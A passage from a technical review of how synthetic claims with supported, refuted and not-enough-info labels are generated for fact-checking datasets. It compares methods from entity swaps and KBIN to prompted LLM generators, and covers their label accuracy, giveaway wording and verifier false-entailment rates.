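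Replacing one entity in a claim with another from the same paragraph is likely to produce true claims by accident, because things mentioned together often took part in the same events. One paragraph describes how the musicians Bogert and Appice joined Beck to form Beck, Bogert & Appice, so replacing Bogert with Appice in a claim about who joined Beck gave another true claim. In a passage about special elections in Maryland, the program extracted "1823" and "January 1, 1823" as separate entities and swapped one for the other to make a claim that was meant to be false.

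*FaVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) avoided most such accidents by using wrong answers that people had already separated from the right ones. It started from ambiguous Google searches for which annotators had written out the possible meanings, each with its own answer. For example, a question about when a film was made could refer to its filming in 2000 or its release in 2001. Swapping the answers gives two false claims, that the film was shot in 2001 and that it came out in 2000. Validators who could search the web agreed with 92.7% of the labels on claims made from ambiguous questions. The method was limited by the supply of such questions, which produced only about 26,000 of the dataset's 188,000 claims. Most of the rest took their wrong answers from a question-answering model's mistakes.

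### Scientific claims and a medical knowledge base

Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, generated claims about biomedical research, where human-written claims are expensive because they require experts. Both of their generators start from sentences that cite another paper. ClaimGen-Entity follows QACG's steps but looks for biomedical terms, while ClaimGen-BART writes the claim without first generating a question. ClaimGen-BART was trained on citing sentences that experts had rewritten as claims for SciFact, and it also takes the neighbouring sentences as input so that it can make a claim understandable on its own.

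Wright and colleagues labeled a generated claim as supported when paired with the abstract of the cited paper, and its negation as refuted. For not-enough-info examples, they used the abstract of the *citing* paper, assuming that its authors wouldn't have needed the citation if their own work had settled the point.

Three annotators with scientific training judged the supported claims by four criteria:

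- Fluency, from 1 (incomprehensible) to 3 (no grammatical errors).
- Whether the claim makes sense without the surrounding text.
- Whether it is about a single entity or process.
- Faithfulness to the source, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (correct and complete). A claim that is correct but leaves something out gets 4, and a related claim that the source doesn't explicitly state gets 3.

To count as acceptable, a claim had to score at least 2 for fluency and at least 4 for faithfulness, and get a yes on the other two criteria. From 100 source sentences, ClaimGen-Entity generated 893 claims, of which 111 (12.4%) were acceptable, and ClaimGen-BART generated 156, of which 69 (44.2%) were. Nearly half of the legible claims from ClaimGen-Entity made no sense out of context, so many claims failed without being false.

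To negate a claim, Wright and colleagues developed Knowledge Base Informed Negations (KBIN). It draws replacements from UMLS, a database that combines hundreds of biomedical vocabularies:

1. Find the biomedical terms in the claim and match each to its UMLS concept.
2. Collect sibling concepts of the same type, such as other clinical drugs, and keep the 20 closest in meaning.
3. Substitute the names of each concept into the claim, and keep the wording that GPT-2, an early language model, rates as most probable.
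4. From the remaining candidates, choose the one that a natural language inference model scores as most contradictory to the original.

UMLS also covers some verbs, so KBIN could change "prevents constitutive stimulation" to "accelerates constitutive stimulation".

The annotators compared KBIN with two simpler methods, on 100 claims each. One swaps in a random entity of the same type, much as QACG does. The other comes from Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*. It hides an important word, has a language model fill the gap and keeps the results that an inference model scores as most contradictory. For each fluent result, annotators judged whether it was false, given the original claim:

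| Method | Fluent | Definitely false | Might be true | Definitely true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random entity | 83 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Saakyan and colleagues | 83 | 10 | 64 | 9 |
| KBIN | 93 | 15 | 75 | 3 |

Only one of the 83 random swaps was a clear contradiction, and even with KBIN, only 15 of 93 were. Most of the others were NEI relative to the original claim, as with FEVER's substitutions. If one drug lowers blood pressure, for example, another may too. The abstracts might contradict some claims that the original sentences don't, but probably not most of them.

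This is consistent with the two coincidences in QACG, because Pan and colleagues counted only replacements that were correct, not ones that might be. The wording of the check matters in the same way for *COVID-Fact*. Saakyan and colleagues report that 76% of the claims above their chosen score were contradictory, but the crowd workers judged whether the original *implied* the new claim, and a claim that isn't implied may be NEI. For example, one counter-claim changes "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions", but a reaction can be both. *FactKG* (2023) later required an inference model to find a contradiction between the original and new claims in both directions. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) was far less strict and labelled claims refuted after pairing them with a different research paper, which would normally make them NEI.

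Faulty labels do little harm in training. On SciFact, a verifier trained on claims from ClaimGen-Entity had a macro F1 of 71.1, and one trained on claims from ClaimGen-BART had 70.9, even though ClaimGen-BART's claims were acceptable more than three times as often. Both used KBIN for the negations. Training on SciFact's own human-written claims gave 77.7. A good training result is not evidence that the same claims would make a good test, because a model can learn a pattern despite many wrong examples, while every wrong label in a test counts against a verifier that answers correctly.

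### Odd wording and limited variety

Choosing the operation that produces a claim doesn't guarantee a well-written sentence. An entity swap that yields "Charlton coach Bordeaux" has the right label, but the sentence looks wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the article. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on FactCC's claims without the articles, and it labelled 82.2% of them correctly, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more common label.

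They instead trained T5, another small language model, to restore phrases blanked out of human-written summaries, given a list of options that included the missing phrases. To generate a false summary, they removed the correct phrases from the list so that T5 would fill the gaps with something else. The results were more natural, and the claim-only score fell to 69.4%, but the labels became less certain. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the "false" summaries and found that only 86% of those meant to misuse material from the article were inconsistent with it, as were 81% of those meant to add new material. In some of the others, T5 had guessed the missing phrase or chosen one that meant much the same.

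A model trained on KBIN's claims alone, without the evidence, did little better than chance on SciFact. Wright and colleagues took this as a sign that the claims' wording contained fewer clues to their labels. But incorrect labels also lower claim-only scores, and most of the negations they checked might have been true.

QACG's claims also lack variety, which is harder to fix. Most restate one fact from the passage, because BART learned to write questions from a dataset in which over 80% of the questions are simple factual ones. In samples of 100 FEVER claims per label, Pan and colleagues found that 38% of supported claims and 16% of refuted ones required common sense or world knowledge. For example, the evidence for "Roman Atwood is a content creator" says that he is best known for his vlogs. A test made only of QACG's claims would seldom show whether a verifier can make such inferences.

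Larger models can write more varied claims from a prompt alone, but their claims also contain giveaways. When *CaseFacts* (2026) had a language model write plausible false versions of legal claims, the false versions averaged 212 characters and were full of conditions such as "unless X occurs". A second prompt, written to match the style of the supported claims, cut the average to 108 characters.

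## Asking a language model for one claim per label, 2023 to 2025

QACG and KBIN relied on question generators, lists of similar words and medical databases to produce a claim with a chosen label. A researcher using a language model that follows written instructions needs none of these and can give it a source, name the label and ask for a claim. The method is cheap and works on any subject, but it is harder to be sure that the labels are correct. Anyone can inspect a rule that swaps one number for another, whereas the instruction "write a false claim" does not specify what counts as false, so that depends on the model.

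The shortest instructions take one line. Sato, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sentence Embeddings with Automatic Generation of Training Data Using Few-shot Examples*, asked Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, for a sentence "logically entailed by" a Wikipedia sentence, or for one that "logically contradicts" it. A separate natural language inference model then labelled the results. It agreed with the intended label this often:

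| Examples in the prompt | Entailed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 90.1% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| (Human-written claims) | 92.9% | 94.1% |

Without examples, nearly two-thirds of the sentences meant to be entailed failed the check. With twenty examples, claims for both labels passed about as often as human-written ones. Some of that gain may be due to style, because the examples came from SNLI and MultiNLI, and the inference model was trained on MultiNLI.

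### What an instruction has to settle

For the Veldmoor Bridge, a fuller instruction for a contradicted claim might read:

> Treat the text below as true and as your only source. Write one claim that must be false if the text is true. You may rely on everyday knowledge, such as that 1932 came before 1945, but on no other facts about the bridge. Use one sentence of at most 20 words. Name the bridge, and don't mention the text.

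For an entailed claim, the second sentence would be a request for a claim that must be true if the text is true. For an NEI claim, it would be a request for a claim about the same bridge that could be true or false even if the text is true.

Without the opening sentence, "false" could mean false in the world. A model whose training data gave a different opening date might then write a claim that contradicts that date but agrees with the source. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) rules this out by starting every label definition with "if the premise is true".

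Instructions differ on whether the writer may use outside knowledge. SNLI's instructions told writers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. In *Beyond Translation*, Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025) tell their generator to use only the information provided when it writes a refuted claim. "The Veldmoor Bridge opened before the Second World War" is clearly entailed under SNLI's rule but doubtful under the stricter one, because the source doesn't date the war. If the instruction doesn't mention outside knowledge, the generator and the verifier may apply different rules.

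The prompt also has to make the direction of the inference clear. Choi and Ferrara (2024), in *FACT-GPT*, wanted examples of tweets that repeat debunked claims, so they asked for a tweet whose truth would make the *given claim* true. A test for a claim verifier needs the opposite, a claim that follows from the given source. If the source gives 1932 as the year the Veldmoor Bridge opened but doesn't mention the weather, the claim "The Veldmoor Bridge opened on a rainy Tuesday in 1932" implies the opening year but doesn't follow from the source. A prompt that asks for a claim that "agrees with" the source would allow it.

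The most common gap in the instructions is how false a contradicted claim must be. *ScienceMeter* (2025), which tests how language models take in new research, asks for a refuted claim that is "relevant but not supported by the given paper". A claim that the bridge cost more than planned would meet that condition, but it is not-enough-info (NEI). In *ScienceMeter*'s own check, 90.2% of its claims strictly followed the rules, but a claim can follow this rule without being contradicted.

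Verifiers can also differ in how they separate refuted claims from NEI ones. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a verifier built on small models, is prompted to label a claim refuted if no credible source supports it. It might therefore label the cost claim refuted and be marked wrong on a test that labels it NEI, even though the generator and the verifier both followed their instructions.

Length limits help because the source may not cover every detail that a longer claim adds. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) includes a prompt for a "very short, concise fact" that a specific part of the source strictly implies. But using the same limit for every label doesn't make the claims equally long. Chung and colleagues ask for fewer than 30 words for every label, and their English supported claims average 16 words while their refuted ones average 12.

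A claim must also make sense without the source. "It opened in the 1930s" fails because it doesn't say what opened. *Med-V1* (2026), which checks biomedical claims against research articles, asks for claims that can be understood on their own. A claim also shouldn't refer to the source or the task. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* screens generated text for words such as "premise" and "contradiction", after finding that a model sometimes wrote several examples instead of one.

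A model may not follow even a clear instruction when the source is long. Before they switched to outlines, Pham and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet whole novels and asked for pairs of true and false claims. Of the 52 results they checked, 15.4% quoted the book or named a chapter despite the instructions. Another 17.3% were duplicates, and 11.5% were invalid, often because a "false" claim was true. One supposedly false claim, that a heroine turned down three proposals because she didn't love the men, was at least partly true.

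Only 26.9% of the claims written from whole books were free of errors, compared with 83.3% of those written from outlines. These errors include wrong chapter references in the explanations. Using outlines eliminated the wrong references and most of the duplicates but did little to improve the labels. Six of the 66 claims written from outlines were invalid, compared with six of the 52 written from whole books.

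### SNLI's instructions, given to four models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had followed, changing only the answer format. The models wrote claims for a third of SNLI's training captions, producing 133,629 claims each. Proebsting and Poliak extended the study in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025).

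They checked 100 claims per label from each model, and the same number from SNLI. This is how often they agreed with the intended label:

| Writer | Entailed | NEI | Contradicted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 87% | 95% | 96% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 99% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 73% | 98% | 98% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 91% | 90% | 83.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 62% | 90% | 79% | 77.0% |

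They dropped PaLM 2 from the rest of the study because its overall figure was below 80%. They had already ruled out several models with public training data because those models couldn't write accurate entailed claims in early trials.

With 100 claims per label, the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd workers on entailed claims could easily be chance, but every writer did worst on that label. An entailed caption can't add any detail that the original leaves open, while a contradicted caption can describe almost any other activity. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" and Llama-2 wrote "A couple is having a picnic in a park". These contradict the original only if all the captions describe the same photo, as SNLI assumes, so GPT-4's perfect score may not hold for other kinds of source.

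#### Giveaway wording

Proebsting and Poliak then trained BERT to guess the labels from the claims alone. It got 72% right on SNLI, 86% on Mistral's claims, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and also the most predictable wording. (Mistral's lower figure may partly reflect its wrong labels, which are harder to guess.)

More than one in five of GPT-4's contradictions, over 10,000 in total, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Mistral used "sitting on a bench" over 10,000 times. Someone checking the claims one at a time might not notice a problem, because a claim that a woman is swimming in a pool does contradict a caption that says she is hiking. The repetition arises because the model answers each prompt separately, without access to what it wrote for other captions. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, but a model couldn't follow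 that advice without access to its earlier answers.

A classifier that could see only ten chosen words still labelled more than 60% of each model's claims correctly. With ten words from SNLI, it barely beat the baseline. These are some of the strongest clues:

| Label | Words that give it away |
|---|---|
| Entailed | "outdoors" (all three models), "There" (GPT-4 and Mistral), "person" (GPT-4 and Llama-2) |
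| NEI | "may" and "could" (Mistral), "friends" (GPT-4 and Mistral), "practicing" (GPT-4 and Llama-2) |
| Contradicted | "swimming" and "pool" (GPT-4), "bench" and "not" (Mistral), "celebrity" and "autographs" (Llama-2) |

Of Mistral's claims containing "may", 98% were labelled NEI, and the figure was the same for "could". The instruction asked for a caption that "might be" true, and Mistral often wrote that uncertainty into the caption. This can make the label wrong as well as easy to guess from the wording. If a caption describes dogs running, "The dogs are chasing a stick" is NEI, but "The dogs may be chasing a stick" is arguably entailed.

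Other clues came from the example about two dogs in SNLI's instructions. "Outdoors" signaled entailed claims from all three models, "catch" signaled NEI claims from Llama-2, and "sitting" and "couch" signaled contradicted claims from Mistral. "Couch" is also a clue in SNLI itself, so the crowd workers seem to have copied it from the example too.

Including examples in the prompt made Llama-2-7B's labels far more accurate in the experiment by Sato and colleagues, but a model given the same example every time may reuse that example's wording. Rotating the examples is one remedy. Sato and colleagues got better training results by combining data generated with four different sets of five examples than by using twenty examples in every prompt.

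The effect of giveaway wording on a test depends on what the verifier was trained on. A verifier that has never trained on GPT-4's claims has no reason to associate "swimming" with contradiction, but some of the patterns also appear in older, crowd-written data. A claim-only classifier trained on the crowd-written dataset SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's claims, compared with 72% on SNLI, so a verifier trained on crowd-written data could have an advantage on a test written by GPT-4. Proebsting and Poliak caution that a model that could use such clues doesn't necessarily do so.

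The 2025 version also includes a check for social stereotypes. When a caption mentions women, GPT-4's contradictions are unusually likely to mention men, suits, meetings and business. Both versions use a single prompt and unfiltered output, so a different prompt might produce fewer giveaways.

### MultiSynFact: three prompts and two filters

Chung and colleagues did filter their claims. Their dataset, MultiSynFact, has 2.2 million pairs of claims and Wikipedia sources in English, Spanish and German, intended mainly for training. They built it as follows:

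1. They sampled 30,000 Wikipedia articles and took eight sentences from each.
2. Mistral 7B wrote claims about each sentence, with a separate prompt for each label.
3. In the same response, Mistral graded its claim from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how well it stood alone, and assigned it a label.
4. The first filter kept a claim only if Mistral's label matched the intended one and its grades for overall quality and standing alone were above 3.
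5. The second filter kept a claim only if a separate multilingual inference model also agreed with the intended label.

Two authors rated ten claims per label for each version of the prompts and revised the prompts until the ratings were above 4 out of 5.

The prompt for supported claims asks for a claim "supported by the evidence". The prompt for refuted claims asks for a "falsified claim" but defines this only as a claim that the sentence doesn't support, which also covers not-enough-info (NEI) claims. The NEI prompt asks for a relevant claim that is "not verifiable based on the evidence provided", but its answer template still asks for a "falsified claim", apparently left over from the refuted version.

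The self-grading has a similar flaw. Mistral grades each claim as "supported", "not supported" or "not verifiable", and the filter treats "not supported" as contradicted. But a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts fits both "not supported" and "not verifiable". Mistral also grades each claim just after being given the intended label, so its agreement isn't independent evidence that the label is right.

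#### Comparatives and the Tolkien example

All three prompts ask for comparisons, such as "larger" or "faster". Chung and colleagues wanted verifiers to learn from claims whose truth can change with a small change in the evidence, as in VitaminC. But many sentences contain nothing to compare. Their main example starts from a statement that, in Tolkien's fiction, "the Elves or Quendi are a sundered (divided) people". Mistral's claims were:

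- Supported: the Quendi, as Tolkien describes them, "are a divided people".
- Refuted: the Elves "are not sundered but united by common ancestry".
- NEI: the Elves' sundering "may have been more profound than that of other fictional divided peoples".

Someone could guess these labels without seeing the source. The refuted claim has the form "not X but Y", which people tend to use when correcting a statement. The NEI claim contains "may" and a comparison with peoples the source doesn't mention. The supported claim has neither and nearly repeats the source. The second half of the refuted claim is also compatible with the source, because a divided people can share ancestors.

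Only the NEI claim makes the comparison that all three prompts requested. The published Spanish and German examples are similar: both NEI claims make comparisons, as does one of the two refuted claims, but neither supported claim does. Three examples are weak evidence about 2.2 million claims, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A supported comparison needs two comparable things in the source, while an NEI comparison can bring in anything from outside. If the model can satisfy the same request more easily for one label than for another, the claim's wording can hint at its label. Chung and colleagues don't report a claim-only test, which would show how common this is.

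The reported ROUGE-L scores measure how much wording each claim shares with its source, on a scale from 0 to 1. English supported claims average 0.50, refuted claims 0.35 and NEI claims 0.24, so a program that measured only overlap could probably label them better than chance. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) found similar shortcuts in another generated dataset, where entailed claims were sometimes near-copies of the source and contradicted ones often depended on a single antonym.

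#### Bad labels or hard claims?

The second filter had very different effects on the three labels. These are the English counts:

| Label | Before the inference filter | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 469,582 | 264,460 | 43.7% |
| Refuted | 479,500 | 179,446 | 62.6% |
| NEI | 572,612 | 451,317 | 21.2% |

It removed about 66% of the refuted claims in Spanish and German. Half of the remaining English claims are not-enough-info, and only a fifth are refuted.

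Many of the discarded refuted claims probably had the wrong label, since the prompt allowed NEI claims. But the inference model also makes mistakes, most likely on claims that take some reasoning. If it tends to label claims "neutral" when it fails to detect a connection, filtering with it will discard difficult supported and refuted claims and keep nearly everything meant to be NEI. The 21.2% is therefore weak evidence that the NEI labels were better.

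The claims that survived the filter share slightly more wording with their sources. Average ROUGE-L rose from 0.47 to 0.50 for supported English claims, and from 0.31 to 0.34 for refuted claims in Spanish and German. The filter could have caused this by removing hard claims or by removing mislabelled ones that had departed from the source. The training results don't show which explanation is right. A verifier's macro F1 on VitaminC was 0.846 in English with the filter and 0.847 without it. In Spanish and German, the filter raised the score by less than a point.

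Having people label a sample of the discarded claims would show whether the filter was right to remove them, but Chung and colleagues don't report doing this. This matters more for a test than for training data, because a test that leaves out the claims one inference model gets wrong will be easy for similar models. A verifier of the same design as the filter, trained on MultiSynFact, scored 0.946 on the dataset's English test claims.

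*Med-V1*, by contrast, selects for disagreement. Its generator writes one "potentially supported" and one "potentially refuted" claim per article, and the pipeline pairs each claim with ten articles. A panel of stronger models then relabels the pairs on which a first model gives mixed verdicts. The original instruction serves only to produce a mix of claims, so a generator's mistake becomes a wrong label only if the panel makes it too.

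### Why different labels failed

Entailed claims were the least valid in Proebsting and Poliak's study, while refuted claims did worst in MultiSynFact, but the two studies measured different things. Proebsting and Poliak measured human agreement on unfiltered claims. MultiSynFact counted how many claims an inference model accepted after Mistral had already rejected some of its own.

Like Chung and colleagues, Sato and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and an inference model, but their entailed claims failed most often. So neither the kind of source nor the automatic check is enough to explain why refuted claims did so badly in MultiSynFact, and the prompts are a better explanation. Sato and colleagues asked for a sentence that "logically contradicts" the source, and SNLI's instructions explain that a false caption must be impossible alongside the original. MultiSynFact's prompt asks only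 for a claim that the source doesn't support.

Before the inference filter, English had slightly more claims that Mistral labeled refuted than claims it labeled supported. The shortage of refuted claims appeared when another model applied a stricter definition, although Chung and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of generating such claims.

This doesn't prove that the wording was responsible, because the models and the checks also differed. A direct test would give the same model the same sources with each version of the instruction. If the wording was responsible, "must be false if the source is true" should fix many of the refuted claims. Entailed claims would probably still be difficult for small models, since the instruction to add nothing is hard to follow.

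### When a model writes the source too

If a model writes both the source texts and the claims, researchers don't need existing documents on the subject. Hosseini and colleagues generated 38 kinds of text, including recipes, legal documents and phone conversations, along with 684,929 claims about them.

Hosseini and colleagues didn't get good claims from plain prompting, so they tuned a very large model on MultiNLI. The model wrote each claim and then labelled it, with no label assigned beforehand. The labels were nearly balanced, with 31% of claims contradicted. WANLI, an earlier dataset, had relied on examples in the prompt, and only 15% of its claims were contradicted even though the examples were balanced. When Hosseini and colleagues tried a smaller model, it often copied part of the source for an entailed claim or made a simple change, such as a negation, for a contradicted one.

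Zhao and Flanigan (2025), in *SYNTHVERIFY*, used prompts alone but divided the work into steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, did the following:

1. It proposed subject areas, such as political news, and described what makes claims in each one hard to check.
2. It planned a document with an introduction, key facts and a conclusion, then wrote it.
3. It picked three aspects of the document, such as its statistics or the reliability of its sources, and wrote a supported claim about each.
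4. It changed a name, time, relationship or attribute in a supported claim to make a refuted one.
5. It replaced the precise details of a supported claim with vague language to make an NEI claim.

In the published example, the document includes a politician's claim that infrastructure spending rose by 12% and independent audits that put the rise at 8%. The supported claim is that audits confirm a rise of only 8%. The verifier only has to find this result because the document already includes the fact-check, which real evidence seldom does.

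The steps made a large difference in training. Zhao and Flanigan compared their method with a single prompt that asked for a document and all three claims at once. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples from each method and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each label:

| Training data | VitaminC | SciFact | FaVIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
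| Single prompt | 35.0 | 34.8 | 58.5 |
| Step-by-step method | 57.3 | 56.2 | 64.0 |

The single prompt barely helped on VitaminC and made the model worse on the other two datasets. Even 30,000 examples from the single prompt helped less than 5,000 from the step-by-step method. Removing the document plan hurt performance more than removing either of the other two steps tested, which suggests that much of the benefit came from more detailed sources.

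The instruction for NEI claims is doubtful, though. Its example changes "a 70% reduction in hospitalization rates" to "a significant reduction in hospitalization rates". If the source reports a 70% reduction, most readers would say it supports the vaguer claim. SNLI's workers wrote *entailed* claims by leaving out detail. An NEI claim has to add something the source leaves open, which removing a number doesn't do.

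Three researchers labelled 50 of the generated examples, and the intended label matched their majority label 79.6% of the time. With so few examples, the true figure could be between about 66% and 89%. Zhao and Flanigan don't break the errors down by label, so it isn't clear how many came from the NEI instruction.

*MiniCheck* reports similar accuracy for its own synthetic training data, which has only two labels. In two samples of 40, the labels matched the annotators' agreed answers 80% and 78% of the time. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their individual answers matched the agreed ones 85% and 88% of the time. Some of the apparent errors in generated labels are therefore cases on which annotators also disagree.

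## Editing a supported claim or its evidence, 2025 to 2026

In the last two steps of Zhao and Flanigan's method, the model edits a supported claim instead of writing a new one. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use such edits. The generator writes a claim that the source supports, then edits it once so that the source contradicts it and once so that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The three versions share a subject and most of their words, so a verifier has to check the part that changed.

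Editing avoids some of the problems with separate prompts. A model that writes false captions from scratch can reuse the same scene, such as a swimming pool, for all of them. Editing requires the model to stay on the original claim's subject. Checking is also quicker, because someone who has already confirmed the supported claim only needs to judge the edit.

### Five edits to one claim

Take the claim "Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge, which first opened to trains in 1932." The two-sentence source entails it. Five possible edits are:

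| Edit | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | Ada Lindqvist did not design the Veldmoor Bridge, which first opened to trains in 1932 | Contradicted |
| Replace a detail | Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge, which first opened to trains in 1951 | Contradicted |
| Reverse cause and effect | Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge because trains had started crossing it in 1932 | Contradicted |
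| Insert a detail | Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge, which first opened to trains in 1932 after two years of delays | NEI |
| Insert a detail | Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge, which had railway tracks when it first opened to trains in 1932 | Entailed |

The claim about railway tracks fails as a not-enough-info (NEI) claim. The source doesn't mention tracks, so a generator prompted to add an unstated detail could easily add them. But trains can't cross a bridge without tracks, so the source implies that the bridge has them. An insertion can also contradict the source by accident. For example, "which had carried trains since 1925" conflicts with a first opening in 1932.

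### Long documents and three kinds of error

In November 2025, *SynClaimEval* applied this method to government reports, medical papers, council meetings and stories. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, did all the writing:

1. It summarised a document in at most 1,000 words.
2. It wrote supported claims from the summary and explained why each was supported.
3. It added plausible but unverifiable information to each claim, without contradicting the document.
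4. It introduced a specified type of error into each supported claim, or replied that this wasn't possible.

Three types of error produce contradicted claims. A *negation* error turns "X occurred" into "X did not occur". An *entity* error replaces a name or changes who did what to whom. A *discourse* error damages the reasoning, for instance by swapping cause and effect.

It isn't clear whether GPT-4o was given the summary or the document when it made the edits. The input is the summary in the printed algorithm but the document in the accompanying description. If GPT-4o had only the summary, it could add a detail that the summary omits but the document contains, and the document would then entail the "unverifiable" claim.

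#### Claims built from graphs

A claim written directly from a summary often restates a single fact. For a report on US senators' office expenses, one such claim is that staff pay makes up about 90% of spending. To get claims that need more reasoning, *SynClaimEval* first had GPT-4o convert the summary into a graph.

An *entity graph* links people, organisations and amounts by their relations. GPT-4o picks a path of up to three links and writes a claim covering the whole path. In the expenses report, one path leads from the account to staff pay, then to 90%, then to "largest category". The resulting claim is that staff pay is about 90% of spending and therefore the largest category. GPT-4o produces a contradicted claim by changing one relation while keeping the entities, and an NEI claim by adding a relation that the report doesn't establish.

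An *argument graph* links a conclusion to the statements that support or oppose it. The claim from this graph is that staff pay is consistently the largest category *despite* variation in the others. To contradict such a claim, GPT-4o treats a supporting statement as an opposing one, or the reverse. This edit is riskier because the report may not contradict the edited claim. If "despite" became "because of", the report would contradict the claim only if it ruled out that explanation. If it had no information about causes, the claim would be NEI.

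#### How good are the labels?

Three annotators checked 540 of the *SynClaimEval* claims, 180 for each label. They were shown the assigned label and agreed with it for 97.2% of supported claims, 97.8% of not-enough-info claims and 99.2% of contradicted claims. *MiniCheck* found much lower agreement, roughly 80%, for its own synthetic data, but its annotators had to choose labels without seeing the intended ones, which is harder than accepting a plausible label.

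GPT-4o also judged the claims, with less favourable results. On documents cut to 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), as in the annotators' sample, it confirmed 98% of negation errors but only about 82% each of entity and discourse errors, averaged over the four document collections. On documents of up to 16,000 tokens, it confirmed about 78% of discourse errors. Either the annotators were too lenient or GPT-4o missed errors it had introduced. The annotators did not check any claims built from graphs, which are longer and probably harder to label.

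#### Training on both kinds of error

*SynClaimEval* also tested whether a verifier needs both contradicted and NEI claims in its training data. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were trained on 4,000 claims, half of them supported. The remaining claims were all NEI in one version and split evenly between NEI and contradicted in the other. The verifiers only had to answer yes or no, so both kinds counted as unsupported.

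The mixture usually gave slightly better results than NEI claims alone. Llama benefited most on FinDVer, a set of human-written claims about long financial reports. Its average F1 there, across the three ways of writing claims, was about 0.55 before training, 0.57 after training on the mixture and 0.53 after training on NEI claims alone. Qwen's scores never differed by more than 0.01 between the two versions, and on two of the three benchmarks both versions scored below untrained Qwen.

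### Seven ways to edit a legal claim

American lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets that explains what the case shows, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A language model that drafts a legal brief may add a note that the cited case doesn't support. *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a test for this problem built from decisions of New York's highest court.

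They first used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract more than 700 real notes from 85 briefs. After removing quotations and notes that took little legal reasoning, they kept 180 as examples of style. A model then wrote up to ten supported claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. The claims had to cover five uses of such notes, including stating a rule, explaining the court's reasoning and describing how it treated an earlier case.

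This gave 849 supported claims. Real notes couldn't supply a balanced test, since lawyers nearly always cite a case because they think it supports them. The model was therefore given the full decision and edited the supported claims in seven ways, producing about the same number of not-enough-info claims and twice as many refuted ones, for a total of 3,396 claims.

Demir and Canbaz tested seven language models as verifiers, giving each the whole decision and one claim at a time. The oldest, Llama 3.3 70B, did so badly on some edits that it's worth calculating the average accuracy with and without it:

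| Edit | Intended label | All seven models | Without Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a statute, person or judge from elsewhere in the decision | Refuted | 91% | 93% |
| Reverse the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 96% | 96% |
| Change a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% | 97% |
| Credit the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Refuted | 87% | 86% |
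| Add a relevant earlier case that the decision doesn't cite | NEI | 74% | 83% |
| Say that the court declined to address an argument that the decision doesn't discuss | NEI | 82% | 84% |
| Add a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | NEI | 83% | 89% |

(The published averages for the three NEI edits are 72%, 80% and 81%, about two points lower than the individual models' scores imply.)

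Llama accepted so many invented citations that its accuracy on them was 24%. The difference between the NEI and refuted labels is less clear when Llama is excluded. The models did slightly better on added details than on claims that confused the majority with a dissent, even though the former were labeled NEI and the latter refuted.

### False entailment rate

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but someone using a verifier to catch unsupported statements cares most about the ones that get through. The *false entailment rate* is the share of contradicted and NEI claims that a verifier wrongly calls entailed. If *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* the verifier's answer, then

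False entailment rate = *P*(*ŷ* = entailed | *y* = contradicted or NEI)

Calculating it separately for each label shows which kind of unsupported claim gets through more often:

| Verifier | Accuracy | False entailment, refuted claims | False entailment, NEI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
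| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven | | 4.3% | 15.4% |

GLM-4.7 is slightly less accurate than Kimi K2 Thinking but has a lower overall false entailment rate, 4.0% against 4.4%. The overall rate depends on the mix of claims. It averages 8.0% across the seven models on PARCEL, which has twice as many refuted claims as not-enough-info ones, and would be about 9.9% with equal numbers of each.

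#### Weak verifiers or doubtful labels?

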